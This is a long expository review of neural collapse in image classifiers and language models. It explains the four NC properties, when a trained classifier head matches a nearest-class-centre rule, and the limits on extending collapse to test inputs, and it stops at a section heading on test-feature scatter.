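# Neural collapse and nearest-class-centre decisions: what they show about a classifier's interpretability, robustness and learned features

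## What is neural collapse, and what was claimed for it?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in neural networks trained to classify images. If training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, its internal representations of images in the same class become nearly identical. The resulting clusters, one per class, end up spaced as evenly as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They claimed that it makes networks more accurate on new images, harder to fool and easier to interpret.

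Their four-part definition is still the standard one, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) starts from it unchanged. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that neural collapse is unrelated to the similarly named "model collapse", the decay of generative models that learn from their own output.

### Feature vectors, centres and spread

A deep classifier has two parts, which are trained together. The first is a stack of layers that turns an input image x into a feature vector h of p numbers. The second is the last layer, called the classifier head, which is linear. It has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each of the C classes, computes the score w_c·h + b_c for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The head can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so if flat boundaries can't separate the classes in the raw pixels, the earlier layers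 have to compute features in which they can.

These definitions assume a balanced training set, with the same number of images in every class. The class centre μ_c is the average of the feature vectors h of the training images in class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all training images. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images, and measures how widely images scatter around their own class centre. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes, and measures how far apart the centres are. The two add up to the total covariance. Papyan and colleagues call Σ_B the signal and Σ_W the noise.

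Training error is the fraction of training images that the network mislabels. Training loss, here cross-entropy, is the average of −log(q) over all training images, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss stays above zero even when the error is zero. For example, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 labels the image correctly but still incurs a loss of about 0.105. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights to reduce the loss after the error first reaches zero, and this stretch is called the terminal phase of training.

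### The four properties

The table lists the four limits and the quantities Papyan and colleagues plotted to track them. The rows of the matrix W are the head's weight vectors, and the columns of the matrix M are the centred class centres μ_c − μ_G.

| Property | Limit as training continues | Quantity plotted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | Σ_W → 0 | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C on the training images |
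| NC2, simplex ETF | all ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal; the cosine between any two centred centres → −1/(C−1) | variation in the lengths; variation in the cosines; average gap between the cosines and −1/(C−1) |
| NC3, self-duality | Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 | squared distance between the two rescaled matrices |
| NC4, nearest class centre | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ | share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

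Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) acknowledged in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* that the limit for NC1 is a simplification. Doubling every feature vector quadruples Σ_W but doesn't change which centre is nearest to each point, so the absolute size of the scatter means little. Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C instead measures the scatter relative to the separation of the centres. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero (Σ_B has at most C−1 of these).

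If ten class centres form a perfect simplex, each at distance 1 from the global mean, and features scatter around them with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, the measure is 0.081. Halving the standard deviation reduces the measure to a quarter of that value.

The original measure ignores scatter in directions along which the centres do not differ. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which counts scatter in every direction. With 512 feature dimensions, the example above would score 5.12 on the simpler ratio but still 0.081 on the original measure. "NC1" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

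NC2 concerns only the centres. A simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, is a set of C vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosine is −1/(C−1). "Equiangular" means that every pair forms the same angle, and "tight frame" means that the vectors together favour no direction of the space they span. The standard version is the columns of √(C/(C−1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/C), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones. For three classes, the first column is (0.816, −0.408, −0.408), and the other two contain the same numbers in a different order. Any rotation or rescaling of these vectors is also a simplex ETF.

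For any C vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is C plus the cosines of the C(C−1) ordered pairs of distinct vectors. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(C−1), and no arrangement can push every pair further apart than the simplex does. In the simplex, three classes lie 120° apart, four lie about 109.5° apart and form a tetrahedron, ten lie about 96.4° apart, and a thousand lie just over 90° apart. With many classes, as Han and colleagues note, the simplex is close to a set of mutually perpendicular directions.

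NC3 is the finding that, late in training, the head's weight vectors match the class centres up to a common scale. The architecture doesn't require this match. The weight vectors are directions along which the head measures features, while the class centres are average feature positions. Combined with NC2, NC3 makes the regions of feature space that the head assigns to each class congruent to one another, with each centre in the middle of its own region. In the ideal geometry, no two classes are therefore more likely to be confused than any other two.

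Under NC4, the head gives the same answers as the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule. This rule ignores the head and assigns an input to the class whose centre is closest to the input's feature vector. Papyan and colleagues proved that, for a head that is optimal for its features, exact NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a 2025 paper on unfamiliar inputs, therefore treats NC4 as a consequence and leaves it out of its geometric measurements.

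It matters whether one counts the disagreements on training or test images. The 2020 study counted them on test images, using the centres of the training images. Kothapalli's 2022 review, *Neural Collapse*, defines the measure on the training set and describes it there as a sanity check. It can be little more than that, because once the training error is zero and the clusters are tight, both rules label almost every training image correctly and therefore agree.

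### The 2020 experiment

Papyan and colleagues used seven standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 (small photographs of objects and animals), and ImageNet (a thousand categories). They cut the unbalanced collections down to classes of equal size, with 5,000 images per class for MNIST, 4,600 for SVHN and 600 for ImageNet. They did not randomly crop or flip the training images, a common practice called data augmentation. Each network therefore trained on the same images repeatedly, which makes them easier to memorise.

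On each dataset they trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), choosing the depths by trial and error. They removed dropout, which randomly silences units during training. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet, and cut the learning rate tenfold twice.

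The 480 trained models come from a search over learning rates, with 25 rates for each of 18 pairings of a network family with a smaller dataset and 10 rates for each of the three ImageNet pairings. For each pairing, the researchers kept the model with the best final test error. The published curves therefore follow 21 networks, all selected for good performance on test images, and don't provide 480 separate confirmations of collapse.

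The study dated the terminal phase from the pass through the training data at which training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. It did not require zero training error because several of the datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never memorise. At intervals the researchers froze the network, ran the training images through it, and computed the centres and covariances. The quantities in the table fell as training went on, and they kept falling well into the terminal phase. The network's last layers were therefore still reorganising when it made almost no mistakes on the training data and further training might have seemed pointless.

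Han and colleagues also found neural collapse when training with squared error instead of cross-entropy, on the same three network families and five of the seven datasets. Σ_W never reached zero in their experiments, so trained networks approach collapse without fully reaching it.

Later work shows that how far a network moves towards collapse depends on how it is trained. For *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 in more than 3,900 runs. In one comparison that followed the 2020 set-up, stochastic gradient descent reduced their measure of NC1 by 99.3% from its starting value, but NC2 by only 63% and NC3 by 75%. AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights directly rather than through the gradient, reduced NC1 by 97%, but NC2 and NC3 by only 32% and 45%. The sum of the head's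 weight vectors, which must be zero under full collapse, grew with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. More specifically, their results suggest that the clusters tighten under either optimiser, while the simplex and the matching head depend much more on which one is used. Since AdamW is the usual choice for transformer networks, the "prevalence" in the 2020 title holds for a particular way of training.

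*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspection of feature layers does not support the collapse of each class to a single point, so the shape of the variation within a class still matters. The measurements of Han and of Zhao support this objection if "collapse" means that the features in a class coincide exactly. The defensible reading of the 2020 result is that scatter within a class becomes small compared with the distance between class centres, which leaves open whether the remaining scatter carries information.

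### The three claimed benefits

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the geometry brings "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". These three claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

Papyan and colleagues measured the first two, generalisation and robustness. For generalisation, they compared accuracy on test images at the start of the terminal phase with accuracy at the end of training. For robustness, they tracked how large a change to a test image was needed to alter the network's prediction as training went on. Test accuracy and robustness both mostly improved.

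Neither comparison isolates collapse as the cause, though. Late in training, the loss falls, the learning rate drops and the clusters tighten all at once, and the study included no network that trained equally long without collapsing. The introduction carefully says only that improvements tend to occur "simultaneously" with convergence to the simplex, whereas the abstract uses the verb "confers". Two years later, the same researchers still described the matter as open. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about their follow-up paper, they said they hoped to work on predicting test performance and adversarial robustness next.

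The 2020 paper reports no experiments on interpretability. Its claim rests on the simplicity of the end state. If neural collapse holds, the last step of the computation in every network is to find the nearest of C class centres. Practitioners, by contrast, tend to regard a trained network as a black box whose final boundaries could be almost anything, and one would expect those boundaries to vary haphazardly between datasets and architectures. The claim concerns the mathematics of the last layer, and the paper did not test whether this simplicity helps a person understand why a network gave a particular image a particular label.

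### Why a simplex?

The 2020 paper also contains an argument that the simplex is the best arrangement available, which would make its appearance less of a coincidence. The argument, borrowed from communication theory, treats each class centre as a codeword sent over a noisy channel. The receiver gets h = μ_c + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and has to work out with a linear rule which of C equally likely codewords was sent. No codeword may be longer than 1, since otherwise moving the codewords further apart would be enough to make mistakes arbitrarily rare. The best arrangement is the one that leads to the fewest mistakes under this limit.

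Papyan and colleagues answer this for vanishing noise, reasoning that NC1 has already made the scatter within each class tiny. In that limit, the probability of a mistake shrinks roughly like exp(−β/σ²), where a larger error exponent β means fewer mistakes. The proof, in the paper's supplement, goes roughly as follows.

1. The probability that small Gaussian noise carries a point a distance d or more in a given direction shrinks like exp(−d²/2σ²).
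2. To turn one codeword into another, the noise has to carry it at least halfway there. For two codewords a distance Δ apart this means d = Δ/2, which gives an exponent of Δ²/8.
3. As the noise vanishes, the closest pair of codewords accounts for practically all the mistakes. The best arrangement is therefore the one whose closest pair is as far apart as possible.
4. That arrangement has every codeword at full length. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, and the largest of the pairwise cosines cannot be lower than −1/(C−1). So the closest pair has a squared distance of at most 2C/(C−1).
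5. Only the simplex ETF and its rotations reach this bound. Dividing by 8 gives the best possible exponent, C/(4(C−1)).

The rule that achieves the exponent puts each boundary halfway between two centres and at right angles to the line joining them, which is the NCC rule. So NC2, NC3 and NC4 all follow from one optimisation problem if NC1 is assumed.

The simplex's advantage over mutually perpendicular codewords shrinks as the number of classes grows. Perpendicular codewords of length 1 have an exponent of exactly 1/4. For ten classes the simplex has an exponent of 0.278, which cuts the probability of a mistake by a factor of about sixteen when σ = 0.1. For a thousand classes its exponent is 0.25025, which cuts that probability by only about 2.5% at the same noise level. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to prefer the simplex on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, but hardly any on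 ImageNet, which has a thousand.

The result was also less new than its authors supposed. They wrote that they knew of no earlier suggestion that simplex ETFs solve an interesting and relevant optimisation problem, but communication engineers had been working on this problem for decades. *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2026) traces it to an observation by Claude Shannon that a colleague reported in 1950, and *A Proof of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2023) credits an engineer named Dunbridge with the low-noise case. The harder question is whether the simplex is still the best choice when the noise is not small, which may well be the case for images the network has never seen. *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (2026), a preprint, claims a proof for every noise level, but the proof needs a separate cap on each codeword's energy. If only the average energy is limited,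 the general claim is false, as a counterexample from 1994 showed. Ordinary training puts no separate cap on the length of each class centre, so even the stronger theorem does not carry over directly to networks.

A more basic gap is that the theorem assumes an ideal designer who picks the centres freely and knows that the noise is Gaussian, whereas a real network is trained by gradient descent on its weights. Papyan and colleagues left it to future research to explain why training produces the same arrangement. Much of the later theory has approached this problem through the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vectors as free variables and leaves out the images.

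## When does the learned classifier head decide like a nearest-class-centre rule?

The claim that neural collapse makes networks more interpretable depends on NC4, the agreement between the classifier head and the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule. Papyan and colleagues gave a short proof that exact NC1 and NC2 imply NC4.

### From the least-squares head to the nearest centre

The proof starts from a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. They held the feature vectors fixed, trained only the head, and used squared error, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. This problem has an exact solution. For balanced classes, the best weights and biases are

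w_c = (1/C) · Σ_T† (μ_c − μ_G)

b_c = 1/C − w_c·μ_G

where Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W is the total covariance. The factor Σ_T† turns the weight vector away from directions in which the features vary a lot, so w_c does not usually point at the centre of class c. The bias sets every class's score to 1/C at the global mean.

The two assumptions about the features then simplify the formula.

1. Under NC1, Σ_W is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B.
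2. Under NC2, every centre lies at the same distance r from the global mean, and the centres spread evenly. Σ_B therefore multiplies every vector in the space they span by the same number, r²/(C−1), and its pseudoinverse multiplies by (C−1)/r².
3. The weights become w_c = α(μ_c − μ_G), with α = (C−1)/(Cr²). They now point at the centres, which is NC3.
4. The score of class c at a feature vector h becomes α(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + 1/C.
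5. The squared distance from h to the centre of class c expands to ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².
6. The first term of this expansion is the same for every class, and so is the last, because NC2 makes it equal to r². Only the middle term can favour one class over another, and it is the score from step 4 with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The class with the highest score is therefore the class with the nearest centre, which is NC4.

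The conclusion holds for every point h in feature space, including points far from all the centres. The centres also don't have to form a full simplex, because step 2 works for any arrangement of centres that spreads evenly over the space it spans, and step 6 only requires that the centres have equal length.

### The version for cross-entropy

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which has no such closed formula. Once a head labels every training example correctly, enlarging its weights always reduces the loss a little more, so no finite set of weights is optimal. The direction of the weights does settle, however. Papyan and colleagues use a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which covers gradient descent on fixed features that a linear head can separate. The weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights (measured by Σ‖w_c‖²) for which

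(w_c − w_c′)·h ≥ 1

for every training feature vector h of class c and every other class c′. In words, the correct class must beat each rival by at least one point on every training example.

Under NC1, all the examples of a class sit at its centre, so the max-margin problem needs only one constraint for each ordered pair of classes. Any component of a weight vector outside the space spanned by the centres adds length without helping to meet a constraint, so the best solution has none. Inside that space, the simplex allows only one solution, with w_c proportional to μ_c − μ_G, and NC4 follows as before. The max-margin version therefore extends the result to the loss that the 2020 networks used.

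The max-margin problem has no biases, though, and the proof measures features from the global mean. A real network has to subtract that mean somehow, and Han and colleagues showed that the bias does this in the least-squares case. For cross-entropy with regularisation and balanced classes, *NEO* (2025) relies on a theorem by Hong and Ling that the bias is zero at collapse. The head then picks the class whose weight vector forms the smallest angle with the feature vector h. If the class centres are all the same distance from the origin, that class also has the nearest centre.

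*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) studies the unconstrained features model with squared error and finds that the bias compensates for labels that do not average to zero. Changing the penalty on the bias moves the class centres continuously between a simplex and a set of perpendicular vectors. Perpendicular vectors of equal length form a simplex once their mean is subtracted, so this change need not affect the nearest-centre rule.

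### What the NCC rule gives up

The Webb–Lowe head is closely related to Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (1936), which uses the within-class covariance Σ_W where Webb and Lowe's formula uses Σ_T. With two balanced classes, both methods give weights in the same direction.

If each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance Σ, the discriminant makes the fewest possible mistakes. It measures distance relative to the scatter in each direction, so a gap of a given size counts for more where the features vary less. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget a class, notes that the discriminant reduces to the NCC rule when Σ = σ²I, that is, when the clouds are round.

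The difference can matter a lot, for example when two equally likely classes have centres (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and shared covariance diag(4, 0.25). The standard deviation is then 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.

| | NCC rule | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the class at (1, 1) when | x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ + 16x₂ > 0 |
| Share of inputs it gets wrong | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Answer at the point (−2, 1) | the class at (−1, −1) | the class at (1, 1) |

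The point (−2, 1) lies 3 units from the class centre at (1, 1) and about 2.24 units from the one at (−1, −1), so the NCC rule picks (−1, −1). But the point is four standard deviations from (−1, −1) along the second axis, and only one and a half from (1, 1) along the first, so the odds in favour of (1, 1) are about 1,100 to 1. Over all inputs, the NCC rule and the discriminant disagree about 16% of the time, and the discriminant is usually right when they do.

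The discriminant is the NCC rule in different coordinates. If we divide each axis by its standard deviation, the clouds become round, the centres move to ±(0.5, 2), and choosing the nearest centre gives exactly the discriminant's answers. Han and colleagues proved a related result, that stretching the feature space doesn't change a least-squares head's predictions if the head is refitted without weight decay. Stretching can change the NCC rule's predictions, so the head and the NCC rule can agree everywhere only if the earlier layers produce coordinates in which Euclidean distance is the right measure.

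Before deep features became standard, researchers had to find such coordinates explicitly. In *Distance-Based Image Classification* (2013), Mensink and colleagues built nearest-class-mean classifiers for large image collections by keeping the image features fixed and learning the distance measure. They could then add a new class just by averaging the features of its images. Kothapalli also points to a 2018 study by Cohen and colleagues, in which networks that had memorised their training data behaved much like a rule that classifies an input by its nearest training examples. The new finding in 2020 was that ordinary training seemed to produce a nearest-centre rule without being designed to.

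### Approaching collapse is not enough

The proof assumes that Σ_W is exactly zero. If Σ_W is small but nonzero, the least-squares head need not be close to the NCC rule.

We can see why by multiplying the covariance in the example by a factor ε and letting ε shrink to zero. The two clouds tighten around their centres, so NC1 holds in the limit. NC2 holds throughout, because two centres measured from their own mean always have equal length and opposite directions. But the least-squares weights point along (1, 16) for every positive ε, which is 41.4° away from the line joining the centres. They jump to (1, 1) only at ε = 0, where the pseudoinverse discards the directions without any variation. Positive ε is the realistic case, since Σ_W kept its full rank in the networks that Han and colleagues trained.

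Weight decay removes the jump. It adds λI to the covariance in the formula, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, so the variance used in each direction is at least λ. Once the scatter is much smaller than λ, its shape has little effect on the head.

| Scatter relative to the penalty (ε/λ) | Direction of the head's weights | Angle to the line joining the centres |
|---|---|---|
| no weight decay | (1, 16) | 41.4° |
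| 10 | (1, 11.7) | 40.1° |
| 1 | (1, 4) | 31.0° |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.37) | 8.8° |
| 0.01 | (1, 1.04) | 1.1° |

So the scatter has to be small compared with λ, not just compared with the gap between the centres. The max-margin head avoids this problem because it uses the smallest weights that meet its constraints. Minimising the weights takes the place of weight decay, and as the clouds shrink to points, the solution approaches the direction of the line joining the centres.

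Collapse also depends on which weights the weight-decay penalty covers. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that, under cross-entropy with weight decay on the head alone, a network can shrink the head and enlarge the features by the same factor. This lowers the penalty without changing the scores, so the network can drive the loss towards zero without collapsing.

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, proved a stronger guarantee for networks that end in at least two linear layers. Their proof covers gradient descent on the whole network and doesn't treat the features as free variables. Low training error and balanced linear layers give NC1. The proof that the centres line up with the weights also requires the features entering the linear layers to be well conditioned, meaning that their spread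 is not vastly larger in one direction than in another.

Pan's (2023) master's thesis, *Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse*, studied networks with no biases in the head, trained with weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics. If the loss is close to its minimum, feature vectors of the same class must have an average cosine near 1, and those of different classes near −1/(C−1). The guarantee becomes stronger as weight decay increases, and Pan's experiments showed the same trend. This fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that the match between head and centres is much weaker under AdamW, which applies weight decay differently.

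### How closely do the rules agree in trained networks?

Papyan and colleagues report that the disagreement between the learned head and the nearest-class-centre rule on test images tends to zero as training continues. They plot these results without tabulating the values, and they give test accuracy only for the head.

The accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the rate at which the rules disagree. The study's ResNet labelled 89.44% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, so if the NCC rule disagreed with it on 1% of those images, the NCC rule would score between 88.44% and 90.44%. Similar accuracies don't imply a low disagreement rate, because two rules that are each right on 90% of images can still disagree on as many as 20%.

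*Topological Neural Collapse* measured this disagreement more recently, in networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with ten random seeds. The disagreement fell from roughly 0.9 before training, about what two unrelated rules would produce with ten classes, to below 0.001 at the end, so the two accuracies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points on these images. But these are training images, on which the two rules are almost guaranteed to agree by that stage.

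*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses the weight vectors of trained heads as if they were class centres, assigning each input to the one with the highest cosine similarity. The paper reports that these vectors work well as prototypes. This supports the alignment in NC3 but doesn't measure how often the head makes the same decision as a nearest-centre rule using the true centres.

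Even if the head and the nearest-class-centre rule agreed on every input, that would not prove that the network has collapsed. In the shrinking example with ε = 0.1, the two rules disagree on only about 0.1% of inputs, although the head still points 41.4° away from the centres. They rarely disagree because few inputs fall in the wedge between the two boundaries. Points in that wedge, such as (−2, 1), still get different labels from the two rules.

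The head and the NCC rule can also agree exactly when the features are widely scattered. If the centres form a simplex and the scatter around them is equal in every direction, Σ_T scales every direction in the space spanned by the centres equally, as Σ_B does in step 2 of the proof. The least-squares weights then point towards the centres, and the head matches the NCC rule on every input, even if the classes overlap so much that both rules are often wrong. NC2, NC3 and NC4 therefore hold without NC1.

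ImageNet may be a real case of this kind. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites the 2020 measurements, in which the NC1 measure is on the order of 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. For simplex centres, this measure is roughly the average squared distance of features from their own class centre, within the space the centres span, divided by the squared distance of that centre from the global mean. A value above 1 means that a typical ImageNet feature vector is further from its class centre than the centre is from the global mean.

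The NCC rule can still work well on features that have not collapsed in any ordinary sense. With a thousand classes, the scatter can spread over 999 directions. If it is equal in all of them, a measure of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 3% of the centre's length in each direction, and the boundary between two centres is about 22 standard deviations from each centre. The scatter in a real network is not equal in every direction, so the actual margin is probably much smaller.

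Training on heavily corrupted inputs can also produce nearest-centre behaviour. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) analyses very wide networks with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that makes their training mathematically tractable. When noise replaces most of the input, the network reduces to comparing each input with one template per class. The form of this rule does not depend on the network's depth or activation function. The study checked the prediction on three-layer networks trained with squared error on 4,000 noisy images of digits, clothing or Japanese characters. It attributes the simpler decisions to the loss of detail in the training data rather than to long training past zero error.

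### Unequal classes

The derivation assumed every class has the same number of training examples. If some classes are more common, a head that minimises total mistakes should favour them, whereas the nearest-class-centre rule does not depend on class frequency.

Suppose a single feature has class centres at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and nine out of ten inputs belong to the class at 1. The NCC rule puts the boundary at 0. A head that minimises mistakes would put it at about −1.10, beyond the rare class's centre, and so would assign an input at that centre to the common class. It would be wrong on 7% of all inputs, compared with 16% for the NCC rule, but it would misclassify more than half of the rare class. The shift in the boundary shrinks as the variance falls. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the boundary is at −0.011, so the two rules would converge if collapse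 only tightened the clusters.

But imbalance also distorts the geometry itself. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang and colleagues studied this with a model that optimises only the last-layer features and the head, under limits on their size. They divided the classes into a common and a rare group and increased the ratio between the group sizes. The angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank until the vectors merged into one, an effect the paper calls minority collapse. This happens because the common classes come to dominate the loss, so keeping the rare ones apart does little to reduce it. Fang and colleagues proved that the merger occurs as the ratio goes to infinity.

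If two classes have the same weight vector, their scores differ only by a constant, the difference in their biases, so the head cannot use the features to tell them apart. The nearest-class-centre rule still could if their centres remained distinct, and the two rules would then disagree on the rare classes.

When the data are imbalanced, NC2 and NC3 fail more than NC1 does. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) notes that features can still collapse onto their class centres, but the centres need not align with the head's weights, and the angles depend on how many examples each class has. The paper proposes averaging the loss within each class first and then across classes, so that each class counts equally. It proves that minimising this loss restores both the simplex and the alignment, however few examples a class has. Binary cross-entropy, a common alternative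 to cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With that loss, the alignment fails for more than two classes unless the head has biases.

### More classes than dimensions

A simplex of C points needs at least C−1 dimensions. Image classifiers with ten or a hundred classes easily meet this condition, but some other systems don't. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives the example of face recognition, where a network may have to distinguish more than 85,000 people with 512 feature dimensions. The paper illustrates the problem with a network that has only two feature dimensions, where three digit classes can form a simplex but ten cannot. It proposes that when there are too few dimensions for a simplex, the class centres and weight vectors spread as evenly as they can over a sphere.

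The learned head can match the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule even when the class centres don't form a simplex. The proof requires only that the centres have equal length and are spread equally across all dimensions, and ten centres spaced evenly around a circle meet both conditions. If the features have collapsed onto these centres, the optimal least-squares head matches the NCC rule at every point in feature space. However, neighbouring centres are only 36° apart, compared with 96.4° for ten classes in a simplex, so a small disturbance can change the predicted class.

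Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, replace the simplex with a criterion that makes sense in any dimension, which is that training maximises the smallest margin between one class and all the rest. They observed this in practical networks and proved it for the unconstrained features model with vectors confined to a sphere, under technical conditions on the numbers of classes and dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) finds that features still collapse to regular figures when there are too many classes for a simplex, though the figures are different (an orthoplex is the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron). An even spread is therefore plausible with many classes, but the exact proof of NC4 applies only where the resulting figure has the required symmetry.

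### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and its feature vector summarises the preceding text. Wu and Papyan (2024) studied language models in *Linguistic Collapse* because language modelling violates every condition under which one would expect collapse. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models.

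- The stories use 29,233 distinct tokens, while the models had between 64 and 1,024 feature dimensions.
- Some tokens are far more common than others. The average token had about 16,000 training examples, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- The same text can have different continuations. Over half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three-quarters of these cases.
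- The models made between one and ten passes through the data, and their training error never came near zero.

Ambiguous contexts are enough to rule out exact collapse. A language model that reads "Once upon a time" at the start of a sequence always produces the same feature vector. The next token is usually a comma but sometimes another token, so that vector is an example of several classes. It cannot lie at the centre of all of them unless their centres coincide.

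Wu and Papyan found a partial version of the pattern. Scatter within classes fell as the models grew and trained for longer, and the centres spread more evenly. The head's weights did not align with the centres, and alignment did not improve with model size. Yet the head and the NCC rule agreed on held-out text far more often than chance, and mostly more often in larger or longer-trained models. Agreement by chance would be rare with 29,233 classes, so exceeding it shows a tendency towards the NCC rule but is far from showing equivalence.

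Part of the mismatch arises because the heads had no biases. As the expansion in step 5 shows, the NCC rule penalises long centres, and a head needs biases to reproduce that penalty when the lengths differ. The lengths did differ in these models. In the most thoroughly trained one, the centre for "wave" had a scaled length of 43.5 and the centre for "well" 55.3, against an average of 106.9. Wu and Papyan attribute such short centres to words with several meanings, whose different uses pull the average in different directions.

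Agreement between the two rules also correlated with better prediction of held-out text. To separate this from the effect of model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement explained about 49% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.0001), slightly more than any of their other measures of collapse. Self-duality explained 32%. However, these copies were small and trained for a single pass, and we cannot tell from a correlation across random seeds whether agreement improves prediction or whether both reflect a training run that happened to go well.

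Later work suggests that more training would not complete the collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) derives a lower limit on the spread of feature vectors within a category of tokens. The limit depends on how much the context reveals about which token of the category comes next. If the context is informative, the model needs different feature vectors to make different predictions, so merging them would reduce its accuracy. Variation unrelated to the next token can still disappear.

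*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the geometry that replaces the simplex when classes are imbalanced or there are too few dimensions. The feature vectors and head weights follow, up to rotation and scale, the singular vectors of a matrix built from the training data, which are its main patterns of variation. The paper finds that these patterns correspond to concepts, so the distances between tokens carry information about meaning. A perfect simplex would lose this information because it places every pair of classes equally far apart.

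## Do new inputs collapse as the training inputs do?

An account of how a network classifies images is useful mainly for new images, because the correct labels of the training images are already known. But most of the evidence for neural collapse comes from training images. NC1 concerns only their feature vectors, which the training loss acts on directly. The loss does not act on the feature vector of a new image, which may lie near a class centre, between two centres, or in a region that contains no training features.

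In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) blamed much of the confusion about the benefits of collapse on papers that don't say which images they mean. They therefore split NC1 into three properties.

### Train collapse, weak test collapse and strong test collapse

Each property requires C distinct points in feature space, one per class. The properties differ in which inputs must reach these points as training time goes to infinity.

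| Property | Requirement in the limit |
|---|---|
| Train collapse | Every training example reaches the point of its labelled class |
| Weak test collapse | Every new input reaches one of the C points, possibly the wrong one |
| Strong test collapse | Every new input reaches the point of its Bayes-optimal class |

The Bayes-optimal class of an input is the most probable class given that input. A classifier that always picks it makes the fewest mistakes possible.

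All three properties must hold for every training-set size n. This requirement is reasonable for train collapse, because a large enough network can memorise any number of examples. Hui and colleagues use the case n = 10 to argue that it is far too strict for strong test collapse.

1. Draw ten labelled examples at random and train until the features settle.
2. By definition, every new input now sits at the point of its Bayes-optimal class.
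3. Anyone who knows which point belongs to which class can read off the best possible answer for any input.
4. Ten examples would therefore be enough to learn features that contain a Bayes-optimal classifier.

The requirement is even stranger for CIFAR10. A random sample of ten images leaves out at least one of the ten classes 99.96% of the time, and a network trained on that sample would still have to map every image of the missing class to a single point, separate from those of the other classes.

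Weak test collapse isn't impossible in the same way, but Hui and colleagues think it is unlikely because the network would have to map a continuous range of images onto C isolated points. Replacing the feature vector with a code for the network's decision (1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others) forces weak test collapse. This works however bad the decisions are, so weak test collapse doesn't imply accuracy. Train collapse doesn't either, because a network can collapse its training set perfectly and classify everything else at random.

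Good test accuracy also does not require collapse on the training set. Hui and colleagues point to models trained for less than one pass through their data, which have not fitted their training set but can match the test performance of models that have.

### How far test features scatter

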